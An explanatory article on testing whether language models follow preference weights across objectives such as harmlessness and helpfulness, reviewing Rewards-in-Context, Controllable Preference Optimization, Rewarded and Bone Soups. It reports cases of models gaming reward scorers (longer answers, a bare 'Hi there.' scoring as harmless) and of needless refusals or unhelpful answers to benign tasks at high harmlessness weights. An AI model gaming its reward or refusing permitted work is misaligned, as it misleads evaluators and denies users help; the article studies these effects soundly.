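# Measuring whether language models follow stated preference weights over several reward objectives

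## What it means for a model to follow preference weights

Some language models accept preference weights along with a user's question. These are numbers that set how much each of several qualities should count in the answer. One user might ask for 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness, while another asks the same model the same question with the numbers reversed and should get a different reply. The field that builds such models is called multi-objective alignment. Testing them is a separate problem because a model can respond to the weights in several conflicting ways that all count as following them.

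In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train an assistant, developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model (a second network that scores answers) to those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The single reward model represents one notion of a good answer, so there are no weights for a user to set. Multi-objective alignment keeps several reward models separate and lets the user state how to balance them.

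### Objectives, rewards and the front

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of the intended effect. They asked a model they had trained with their method, MAESTRO, which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals such as deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, moose and bear, and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it still gave a list but added that the user should check local laws and hold the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

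The *objectives* here are harmlessness and helpfulness, and the numbers are the *preference weights*. Each objective has one weight, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. A particular choice of weights, such as (0.5, 0.5), is a *setting*. Each objective also has its own reward model, which in practice defines the objective. Lee and colleagues scored harmlessness and helpfulness with two networks built on GPT-2 Large, an old, small language model. In their plots, an answer counts as harmless if the harmlessness network gives it a high score, so any defect in that network distorts the measurement.

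The usual way to combine weights and rewards is the *weighted sum*, which the literature also calls linear scalarisation:

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_M r_M

Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, and a thorough one scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, the cautious answer has a weighted score of 0.69 and the thorough one 0.52. Reversing the weights changes the scores to 0.41 and 0.68, so the thorough answer becomes the better one.

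Single answers are noisy, so researchers run the model on many questions at one setting of the weights w and average each reward, which gives a *reward vector*, r(w). One reward vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. From any of them, raising one objective means lowering another. Nobody knows the true front of a language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that it depends on the training procedure, so a front in a published plot joins the best points that researchers have reached.

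In the basic experiment, called a *sweep*, Lee and colleagues run a model at eleven weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and plot the resulting reward vectors. The points spread out along a curve if the model responds to its weights and cluster together if it doesn't.

Results under different preference weights can also cluster without any fault in the model, because the objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model that had not been optimised for either objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they usually ranked the answers in opposite orders. Those for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on about 44%, which leaves far less to trade off.

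### How the weights get into the model

The simplest way to give a model preference weights is as text. Lee and colleagues put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the question. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tag and a number for each objective. Both methods use a single model, which has to be trained so that its answers depend on the numbers.

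In Rewarded Soups, Rame and colleagues train one copy of a model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the copies' parameters in the proportions that the user states. With weights of (0.7, 0.3) for harmlessness and helpfulness, each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the harmless copy plus 0.3 times its value in the helpful one. Networks are not linear, so averaging their parameters need not work in general. The method relies on the observation that copies with a shared starting point stay close enough to average. If the averaged models trace the Pareto front, then for every weighting of the rewards, some average is optimal, but its proportions need not equal the reward weights. Rame and colleagues either set the proportions equal to the reward weights or tune them on separate samples.

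Multi-objective decoding combines models' predictions without changing their parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) again starts from one model per objective. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The method raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product. The justification for this rule is that RLHF normally includes a penalty, of strength β, on drifting away from the starting model. Under that penalty, the ideal model for reward rᵢ gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀·exp(rᵢ/β), where π₀ is the starting model's probability. Raising these probabilities to powers wᵢ that sum to 1 and multiplying them gives a result proportional to π₀·exp(w·r/β), which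 is the ideal model for the weighted sum of rewards, w·r. This holds exactly for whole answers, while picking the top token at each step approximates it.

The remaining method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every setting of the weights. *MetaAligner* (2024) gives MORLHF's objective as the weighted sum of the rewards minus the drift penalty, averaged over questions and answers. Covering eleven settings takes eleven training runs, and a user who wants a setting outside those eleven, such as (0.73, 0.27), needs another run. Few people would deploy this, but it is a natural baseline for methods that need less compute.

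*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) divides methods into those that merge models after training and those that combine the objectives during training. This distinction is useful for testing. A model merged with preference weights of (0.7, 0.3) was never trained on that combination, so whether it follows the weights has to be tested for each merge.

Most of these methods in effect maximise a weighted sum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this for a range of algorithms for training agents, including one whose designers present it as constrained optimisation. The weighted sum is therefore an obvious candidate for what the weights mean.

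### Four things "following" can mean

Researchers interpret weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" in at least four ways. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the lack of a clear meaning as a reason to avoid such inputs.

**Maximising.** The model should produce the reward vector with the highest weighted sum at the stated weights. This is the meaning built into MORLHF. It has a solid property in its favour, which Lee and colleagues spell out: if all weights are positive, a maximiser always lands on the Pareto front. (At a weight of exactly zero it may leave free improvements in the ignored objective on the table.)

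**Direction.** When the weight on an objective goes up, the reward for that objective should go up too, or at least not fall. Testing this requires comparing rewards at different weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that play games, describes this as a natural assumption that researchers often leave implicit. The paper uses the broader term *controllability* for how far changes in the weights produce the intended changes in behaviour.

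**Proportion.** Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 should yield rewards in the ratio 7 to 3. He et al. train towards something close to this by applying a penalty when the squared gap between the rewards and the weights exceeds a threshold. They also warn that higher rewards are not always better when the goal is controllability.

**Level.** The user names a target score for each objective, and the model should hit it. These scores are not strictly weights, since they need not sum to 1 and don't indicate the relative importance of the objectives. Two well-known methods, Rewards-in-Context and Controllable Preference Optimization, put such scores in the prompt, and papers still compare them with weight-based methods in the same plots.

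### Fish and wood

A toy task in the paper by He and colleagues shows how much these meanings differ. The agent is a fisherman who either fishes or gathers wood at each of 200 time steps. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and every success adds 1 to the matching reward. An agent that spends k steps on wood can expect k/2 pieces of wood and (200 − k)/2 fish. If x is the expected amount of wood and y is the expected number of fish, the front is the straight line x + y = 100. The task counts rewards directly, so it needs no reward models, and the best possible result is easy to calculate.

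With weight 0.7 on wood and 0.3 on fish, the weighted sum along the front is 0.7x + 0.3(100 − x) = 30 + 0.4x, which increases with x. The maximum is therefore 70, at (100, 0), so the agent should collect only wood. The proportional point, (70, 30), gives only 58. If the user had instead named a level, say 40 fish, the agent should finish at (60, 40), where the sum at these weights is 54.

The table adds an invented "timid" agent whose wood total is 45 + 10w at weight w. This agent fully satisfies the direction meaning, even though its wood total changes little with the weight. Each cell gives wood and fish, with the weighted sum in brackets.

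| Weight on wood | Maximising agent | Proportional agent | Timid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 100 (90) | 10, 90 (82) | 46, 54 (53.2) |
| 0.3 | 0, 100 (70) | 30, 70 (58) | 48, 52 (50.8) |
| 0.5 | any point (50) | 50, 50 (50) | 50, 50 (50) |
| 0.7 | 100, 0 (70) | 70, 30 (58) | 52, 48 (50.8) |
| 0.9 | 100, 0 (90) | 90, 10 (82) | 54, 46 (53.2) |

The maximising agent does the same thing at a weight of 0.6 as at 0.9, switches at 0.5, and never does worse than the others on the weighted sum. The proportional agent changes its behaviour gradually as the weight changes, and its weighted sum falls below the maximising agent's by up to 12.5 points, with the largest loss at a weight of 0.75.

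He and colleagues ran both kinds of training. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, produced one agent that takes the wood weight as an input. They evaluated it at nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9, averaging over 20 episodes at each weight. Its results lay on the front and close to the rays that mark the proportions. The baseline, Linear PPO, used the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO in a separate run for each of the same nine weights, maximising the weighted sum. One objective tended to dominate the baseline's results.

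He and colleagues conclude that the baseline "fails to follow the preference vectors". That is right if following the weights means matching their proportions, but nearly backwards if it means maximising the weighted sum. With a wood weight of 0.7, a run that ends at (100, 0) has the highest possible weighted score, 70, and the agent at (70, 30) scores 12 points less. The experiment is good evidence that Multi-Objective Control can turn weights into proportions, but not that weighted-sum training failed to maximise the weighted sum.

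How much the two meanings differ depends on the shape of the front. Nakayama, in *Multi-Objective Optimization and Its Engineering Applications*, makes the general point that when the front is a straight segment, a weighted-sum optimiser typically returns an end point, even if the user wants the middle. When the front dents inward, there may be no weights that select a balanced option. For example, if three options have reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), nothing dominates the third, but it never wins under weights that sum to 1, because it scores 0.45 and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. A model that alternated at random between the extremes could average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced option on both objectives, but Lee and colleagues call free mixing of this kind an idealisation for any single trained model. When the front bulges outward, a maximiser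 moves along it gradually as the weights change, and the two meanings differ less.

The meanings also differ in how they depend on the reward scales. Unlike counts of fish or wood, reward-model scores have arbitrary units and an arbitrary zero. Suppose each fish scored 3 points instead of 1. At (0.7, 0.3) the maximising agent would now only fish, since 0.3 × 300 is greater than 0.7 × 100. The proportional agent would instead gather more wood, 87.5 pieces, to keep the scores at 7 to 3. The timid agent's ordering would not change. Adding a constant to one reward would change the proportional agent's choice but not the maximising agent's. So any claim that a language model matches its weights in proportion depends on how the rewards are normalised. He and colleagues rescale theirs using a running mean and standard deviation.

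### What exact maximisation guarantees about direction

A perfect maximiser satisfies the direction meaning with two objectives, but may not with three. A simple check of ordering may therefore be unfair to some methods when there are three objectives.

Let r(w) be the reward vector that an exact maximiser reaches at setting w, out of some fixed collection of attainable vectors, and let r(w') be the one it reaches at w'. Both vectors are available at both settings. Since r(w) is the best choice at w, and r(w') the best at w',

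w·r(w) ≥ w·r(w')

w'·r(w') ≥ w'·r(w)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(w − w')·(r(w) − r(w')) ≥ 0

In words, the change in the weights and the change in the rewards never point in opposing directions overall.

With two objectives, raising the first weight by d lowers the second by d. The inequality then means that the change in the first reward must be greater than or equal to the change in the second. If the first reward fell, the second would have to fall at least as far. The old vector would then be better on both objectives, and a maximiser would have kept it. So the first reward never falls as its weight rises, though it may stay the same, as it does for the fisherman between weights of 0.6 and 0.9.

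With the drift penalty used in real training, raising an objective's weight can sometimes lower its average reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely under the starting model, and β = 1. Answer A scores 0 on both objectives, and answer B scores 1 on the first and 2 on the second. At weights (0.1, 0.9), B has a weighted sum of 1.9, and by the exponential formula above the ideal model gives it with probability 0.87. At (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. The average first reward therefore falls from 0.87 to 0.75 even though the first weight rises, because B scores higher on the second objective, whose weight falls. This reversal requires objectives that largely agree, so it doesn't occur when they conflict, as harmlessness and helpfulness mostly do.

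With three objectives the guarantee fails even without a penalty. Suppose the objectives are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the model can only choose between a plain answer scoring (0.5, 1, 0) and a joke scoring (0.4, 0, 1). With weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the plain answer has the higher weighted reward, 0.80 to 0.18. With weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the joke does, 0.72 to 0.25. The weight on harmlessness has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, but the harmlessness reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 because the changes in the other two weights decided the choice. A test that correlates each reward with its own weight would mark this model down, even though it chose the best available answer both times.

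The test's designer can avoid this problem by raising one weight and shrinking the others in proportion. The others then act as one combined objective, so the two-objective argument applies again. Sweeps that cover all combinations of three weights can still run into the problem.

The exception can also occur when the options form a continuous range instead of just two answers. In Nakayama's example, the aim is to minimise three costs, and the attainable region is a solid ball of radius 1 around the point (1, 1, 1). With equal weights, each cost is about 0.423. A user who wants the first cost much lower and the second a little lower sets the weights in the ratio 10 : 7 : 1. The second objective's share of the weight rises from 1/3 to 7/18, but its cost gets slightly worse, at about 0.428, because the first weight has grown even more. Nakayama concludes that there is no positive correlation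 between a weight and its outcome. Given the inequality above, that is too strong as a general statement, but it is a fair warning to someone adjusting three weights by hand.

Nakayama's remedy is to have people state target levels instead of weights. On the same ball, a user who asks for costs of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50 gets 0.366, 0.416 and 0.516. Each cost is 0.016 above its target, and the two that the user wanted to lower have both come down. However, the user has to accept explicitly that the third cost will rise.

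## Rewards-in-Context and Controllable Preference Optimization: asking for target scores

Two language-model methods from early 2024 roughly follow Nakayama's recommendation by putting target levels in the prompt. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets users state weights, which it converts into targets. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets users set the levels directly. Both papers used 7-billion-parameter models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but later papers reuse the questions, reward models and plots from *Rewards-in-Context*.

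### Turning weights into target scores

Yang and colleagues start with a dataset of questions and answers of mixed quality, and score every answer with each reward model. They rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, round it to one decimal place, and write the scores after the question, each behind a marker for its reward. Then they apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict a given answer token by token. For example, if an answer scored 1.2 on harmlessness and −0.5 on helpfulness, those two scores appear after the question, so the model learns what answers with such scores look like. Bad answers help because they show the model what a low score means. In a check with a single reward, answers scored higher when the requested score was higher.

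Few answers in the dataset score near the top on both rewards, so the online stage produces more of them. Yang and colleagues draw 20,000 training questions and have the fine-tuned model answer them, requesting the maximum score on every reward except one, which gets a random target. They score the new answers and replace the requested scores in the prompt with the obtained ones, so the labels are correct even when the model misses its targets. They discard only the answers that score at or below a threshold on every reward (for example, the 70th percentile of each), mix the rest with original data filtered the same way, and fine-tune again. They ran two such rounds for harmlessness and helpfulness. Most of the improvement came from the extra training on new answers, and the filtering added a little.

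The trained model responds to scores, but the user supplies weights. A target is a point on a reward model's scale, so any conversion from weights has to know where that scale begins and ends. The simplest rule stretches the weight over the range:

target = w × (max − min) + min

Yang and colleagues found that this rule gives a worse front. At equal weights it sets both targets to middling scores, even if the model could do better on both objectives. Let zᵢ be the target for objective i, rescaled so that 0 is the minimum score and 1 the maximum. They therefore choose the z that maximises the weighted sum w·z subject to ‖z‖ₚ ≤ 1, a constraint that stands in for the unknown trade-off. With p = 2 and two objectives, the attainable targets fill a quarter circle, and the solution is zᵢ = wᵢ/√(w₁² + w₂²). With p = ∞ they fill a square, and the solution sets both targets to their maximum.

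That corner is the solution for any positive weights, because in a square both objectives can reach their maximum at once. Yang and colleagues therefore add a hand-chosen rule to make the targets depend on the weights. With N objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum as the target, and one with a smaller weight w gets a target N·w of the way from its minimum to its maximum. They report that p = 2 and p = ∞ perform about equally well, and use p = ∞ in their main experiments because it is simpler. The table gives the targets for harmlessness and helpfulness, in that order, when both scales run from −4 to 4.

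| Weight on harmlessness | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4, 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.6, −1.6 | 3.4, −0.8 | 4, 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

Yang and colleagues set the limits, roughly ±4, to the largest and smallest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution. They did this instead of using the dataset's own extremes so that a few outlying answers would not set the scale. Real rewards may not follow a normal distribution, however. If no training answer scored above 2 on helpfulness, the p = ∞ rule would request a score higher than any in the training data whenever the helpfulness weight was above 0.375, and changing the weight above that point might have no effect.

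All three rules translate a weight of zero into a request for the lowest score on the scale, although a zero weight ought to mean that the user doesn't care about that objective. With all the weight on harmlessness, the prompt therefore specifies the lowest helpfulness score. The published examples fit this. In one, a user asks how to proceed with a fake identity when applying for a job as a bank teller, and at full harmlessness the model replies by asking what a fake identity is. Yang and colleagues note that answers at this end often amount to "I don't understand". They attribute this to prioritising harmlessness, but the mapping may be partly responsible, because a model that exactly maximised the weighted reward would ignore helpfulness at that setting, whereas this prompt steers the model towards unhelpful answers.

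For the same reason, raising the harmlessness weight from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the harmlessness target at 4 but lowers the helpfulness target from 2.4 to −2.4. Any gain in harmlessness in that range must come from the lower helpfulness target.

### The harmless, helpful and humour test

The questions come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 160,000 prompts and answers that people compared for quality. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 test questions, generated up to 128 tokens per answer, and averaged each reward at each setting. They ran their own method and Rewarded Soups at weights in steps of 0.1, and MORLHF, which needs the most compute, at only five weights. All three methods used Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. They plotted the results with one reward on each axis, one curve per method, and the weight printed inside each marker.

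For harmlessness against helpfulness, and for humour against helpfulness, the Rewards-in-Context curve lay outside the MORLHF curve, which lay outside the Rewarded Soups curve. Rewards-in-Context also used less compute, at 153 GPU hours including both online rounds, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for MORLHF.

The scores from three small networks determine what counts as success. Ray2333's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, describes the harmlessness scorer as a GPT-2 Large network trained only on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The scorer is about 74% accurate on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. Ray2333 also supplied the helpfulness scorer and confirms in *gpt2 large helpful reward model* that Rewards-in-Context used it. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured the helpfulness scorer's accuracy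 at 73% in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*.

Both networks tend to give higher scores to text with certain surface features. Fu and colleagues generated answers with higher and higher helpfulness scores, and found that the answers grew longer and that the correlation between length and score rose sharply. They stopped after three rounds to avoid gaming the scorer. One of their harmlessness test questions asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick. With 90% of the weight on harmlessness, Llama-2 replied "Hi there." and received 1.91 for harmlessness and −2.34 for helpfulness. Almost any text that ignores such a question is harmless, so an empty reply can score high on harmlessness, as a thoughtful refusal can.

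The humour scorer, *humor-no-humor*, has a narrower task still, which is to separate jokes from other text. Its Hugging Face page describes a small classifier built on DistilBERT, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.95 on evaluation data described only as "joke/no-joke". The page doesn't mention assessing whether a joke is funny or answers the user's question.

Yang and colleagues used the same scorers to label the training answers and to grade the finished model, so a model that learns a scorer's quirks from the labels also gets higher grades for them. Lee and colleagues later found that the method's results fell when they graded it with reward models that had not been used in training.

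Reading the plots takes some judgement even if the scorers are sound. When one curve lies wholly outside another, the outer method offers better trade-offs, but when the curves cross, the reader has to decide which region matters. A line drawn through five points also looks much like one drawn through eleven, although the segments between points represent models that nobody trained. Sampling noise is a smaller worry. If scores at one setting have a standard deviation of about 1, their average over 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.02, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

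A curve's position doesn't show whether the model followed its weights, because the curve would stay the same if the settings were shuffled among the markers. To see whether harmlessness rises with its weight, readers have to check the small printed numbers by eye. Bone Soup, a later method, and the paper by He and colleagues introduced numerical scores for this. The plots also omit the requested targets, so readers can't tell whether a poor point comes from a model that missed its target or a mapping that chose a bad one.

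The position of a curve can also reflect where training began. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, Rewards-in-Context clearly beat both baselines on faithfulness to the source. The baselines started from a Llama-2 model whose high faithfulness score had dropped after fine-tuning on preferred summaries, while Rewards-in-Context started from the original model. Yang and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation. The choice of starting model is a fair point in favour of their recipe, but it has little to do with whether a model follows the stated weights.

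Average scores also don't show how a model reaches the middle of the front. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the other half in full can land on the same point as one that gives careful answers throughout. Fu and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores for their own method at helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As the weight increased, the bulk of the helpfulness scores moved gradually up while harmlessness moved down. Few papers include this check, though it takes little extra work once the answers have been scored.

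### Controllable Preference Optimization: requested and obtained levels

Guo and colleagues put tags such as "Helpfulness:5" before the question. Users can set a level for one or more objectives and leave the rest open. For an objective with a requested level cᵢ, the goal is to maximize −|Pᵢ − cᵢ|, where Pᵢ is the level the model achieves. Overshooting therefore counts as an error, just as undershooting does. For objectives left open, the goal is a high Pᵢ.

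Controllable Preference Optimization trains Mistral-7B in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 examples, of which 60,000 are general chat and the rest carry tags that match the ratings of their answers. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for helpfulness and honesty. This stage closely resembles the labelling step in Rewards-in-Context.

The second stage adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. Guo and colleagues define the better answer as the one with the higher score R = Σ ωᵢgᵢ, where ωᵢ is a fixed weight on objective i. For an open objective, gᵢ is the answer's rating, and for a controlled one it is −λ|rating − cᵢ|, where cᵢ is the requested rating. Suppose the tag requests helpfulness 3 and leaves honesty open, the two objectives have equal ω, and λ is 0.5, the value in their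 training data. An answer rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty scores higher than one rated 5 and 4, although ordinary DPO would prefer the second. If the second answer were also rated 5 for honesty, the two would tie. The researchers built 120,000 pairs this way.

To test control, they requested each level in turn and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions; honesty with HaluEval 2.0, which tests for made-up facts; and harmlessness with 200 prompts from HackaPrompt, a collection of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The table shows average grades for three versions of the training.

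| Requested level | Helpfulness, first stage only | Helpfulness, first stage and ordinary DPO | Helpfulness, full method | Honesty, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.80 |

Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control the model had learned in the first stage, while the full method strengthened it considerably. The honesty grade fell between levels 2 and 3, when it should have risen. Harmlessness has only two levels because its training ratings were 0 or 1. Its grade rose from 1.56 at the low level to 7.64 at the high level with the full method, but fell from 7.50 to 7.20 with ordinary DPO.

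Requests run from 1 to 5 and grades from 1 to 10, but Guo and colleagues don't say how to convert between them. A linear conversion gives target grades of 1, 3.25, 5.5, 7.75 and 10. The full method then misses the helpfulness targets by 1.1 points on average, and the DPO version by 2.8. Nearly 90% of that difference comes from levels 1 and 2, where the model is supposed to write bad answers. At levels 4 and 5, the levels people would want, the two versions do almost equally well. Raising the request from 4 to 5 added only 0.05 to the full method's grade. The method scored 7.11 with the same level-5 request in the paper's main comparison, so a difference of 0.05 means very little.

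The headline row of that main comparison gives the method 7.11 for helpfulness, 8.66 for honesty and 7.30 for harmlessness. The average is 7.69, well above the 6.71 of the best baseline trained on the same data. But each grade comes from a different setting, the one with the matching tag. With a single tag used on all three benchmarks, the method averages 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the tag. The method is meant to let users switch tags to suit the situation, so a user could do what the headline row describes, provided that someone knows in advance which questions are dangerous. The baselines were run without that information.

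Human grades on a sample of answers give some support to GPT-4's scores. The annotators' averages on the three benchmarks were 7.05, 8.55 and 7.11, compared with 7.11, 8.66 and 7.30 from GPT-4, and Guo and colleagues put the similarity above 90% on each. These averages match the results for level-5 requests, so the check probably leaves out the low levels, where most of the control shows up. GPT-4 also rated the training answers, so the model was trained and tested on the same judge's ratings, and the human check doesn't remove that overlap.

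### Checking a level and checking a weight

Whatever its flaws, this test can mark each output right or wrong without reference to other answers or models. The evaluator grades the answer, converts the grade to the scale used in the request, and compares it with the requested score.

Weights can't be checked this way, because the output alone doesn't show whether a better one was attainable. Suppose a model at weights (0.7, 0.3) returns the reward vector (0.6, 0.5), which has a weighted sum of 0.57. The model has followed its weights perfectly if no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum, but not if it could have returned (0.9, 0.4), which has a weighted sum of 0.75. The tester therefore has to estimate the Pareto front first, and a model judged close to optimal can turn out to be well short of it when a better method appears.

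What a model can attain also affects how well it hits requested levels. A model that can't write answers worth 10 out of 10 will miss a request for level 5, however well it follows requests otherwise. A model can also hit a target exactly with an answer that could have been better on both objectives, because the level test doesn't penalise this. Guo and colleagues varied λ, which sets how much hitting the requested level counts in training. As λ rose, control kept improving, while quality improved at first and then declined. They recommend setting λ to 0.4.

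Rewards-in-Context puts target levels in the prompt, but the fair test for it is the one for weights. At equal weights, the prompt requests a score of 4 on both rewards, which is four standard deviations above average and which hardly any answer could reach. Grading the method on its distance from those targets would be unfair, because they work more as directions in which to push the scores.

### Do harmlessness and helpfulness conflict?

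Researchers disagree about how much room there is to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) found little. Their method, AlignEZ, requires no training. It prompts a model to write good and bad answers, finds the directions in the model's internal activations that separate them, and shifts the activations along those directions. The researchers tested nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores followed the weights when they traded humour against either helpfulness or harmlessness, but the weights had limited effect when they traded helpfulness against harmlessness. They attribute this to an inherent correlation between the two, and note that the model's directions for them were similar.

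Fu and colleagues instead found that helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated on two datasets. They scored answers from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and calculated Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

| Study | Model | Questions | Scorers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | Llama 3.2-3B, steered | 300 from HH-RLHF | two outputs of one network, ArmoRM | little room to steer |
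| Fu and colleagues | Phi-2 | HH-RLHF | the two GPT-2 networks from Rewards-in-Context | rho = −0.51 |
| Fu and colleagues | Phi-2 | SafeRLHF | two GPT-2 networks they trained themselves | rho = −0.61 |

The questions are an unlikely explanation because they come from the same dataset in the first two rows. The scorers are a more likely one. One GPT-2 network favours long answers and the other gave "Hi there." a high score, so the two conflict over how much an answer should say. The two ArmoRM scores come from a single network and could easily rise and fall together. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-2 scorers and measured 26% agreement, which fits this pattern. That is a Kendall rank correlation of −0.48 (26% agreeing minus 74% disagreeing). No one in this group scored the same answers with both sets of networks, which would show whether the scorers are the cause.

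Fu and colleagues looked at answers from an unsteered model, while Adila and colleagues looked at whether their steering worked. A method whose two steering directions are nearly the same can't control the objectives separately, even if the objectives do conflict. The results from Adila and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence about the objectives than about AlignEZ.

Neither result shows the front directly. A mediocre model can often improve on both objectives at once, however the two scores correlate across its answers, and Fu and colleagues raised helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together when they applied their method to Phi-2. Their ice-pick example also suggests that the objectives conflict only mildly near equal weights and sharply near the extremes. Moving from a 90% weight on helpfulness to equal weights lowered helpfulness by 0.12 points and raised harmlessness by 2.53.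 Moving from equal weights to a 90% weight on harmlessness lowered helpfulness by another 4.04 points and raised harmlessness by only 1.20. The example covers a single question, but its scores have the shape of a front that bulges outward.

Some apparent conflicts between objectives come from training. With a tag for maximum harmlessness, the model from Guo and colleagues scored only 4.09 for helpfulness on MT-Bench, compared with 7.11 under the helpfulness tag. MT-Bench contains everyday tasks, such as writing the opening of a short story, which can be answered both harmlessly and helpfully. The model had probably learned to associate harmlessness with being less helpful. Even a reply to a dangerous question can be helpful without causing harm. When asked how to hide money from the police, with all three tags set to 5, the model declined and listed legal ways to protect wealth, and GPT-4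 rated the reply as highly helpful.

Yang and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on pairs of rewards that mostly agree. One pair was two versions of the same general reward model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60. The other was a summary's length and its reading difficulty, with a correlation of 0.35. The method produced no clear front for either pair. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model attended to one reward and ignored the other. The mapping may have contributed, since at extreme weights it sets a very high target for one reward and a very low target for the other, a combination that is rare in training data when the two rewards rise and fall together. But even a perfect model might have had little room to trade one reward for the other. Training one model on each reward alone and comparing the two would help separate these explanations. If each scores nearly as well as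 the other on both rewards, changing the weights can make little difference.

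## Bone Soup: six scores for one sweep of the weights

In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Bone Soup, a variant of Rewarded Soups. They plotted each sweep of the weights and summarised it in six scores. They took most of these scores from earlier work on multi-objective optimisation and defined one, controllability, themselves.

### Merging models trained on mixed rewards

Xie and colleagues show how merging models trained on one reward each, as Rewarded Soups does, can go wrong. Their example is a toy model with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

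r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

A model trained only on r₁ ends at (1, 1), and one trained only on r₂ ends at (3, −1). At equal weights, ordinary merging gives their midpoint, (2, 0), where the weighted sum is −3.5. The highest weighted sum is −2.6, at (2, −0.6). This optimum is closer to y = −1 than to y = 1 because r₂ penalises errors in y four times as heavily as r₁ does.

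Bone Soup trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model maximises 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and ends at about (1.8, −0.45). The other maximises 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and ends at about (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint is about (2, −0.58), where the weighted sum is within 0.001 of the best possible.

Since each model already serves both rewards, the user's weights no longer work directly as merging coefficients. The method therefore puts the mixtures into the columns of a matrix B. With two objectives, the columns are (β, 1 − β) and (1 − β, β), where β is the share of a model's main reward and lies between 0.5 and 1. With more objectives, the other rewards split the remaining 1 − β equally. The merging coefficients λ are the numbers that make the mixtures add up to the user's weights w:

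Bλ = w, so λ = B⁻¹w

For two objectives, this gives λ₁ = (w₁ + β − 1)/(2β − 1) and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. If β is 0.6, a user who asks for (0.6, 0.4) gets the first model unchanged. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) give coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and weights of (1, 0) give 3 and −2. A negative coefficient means the merged model lies beyond the trained models instead of between them. Xie and colleagues also tried merging by the raw weights without the inversion, and got worse results. This is unsurprising, because with β at 0.6 the raw weights can only produce mixtures between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4).

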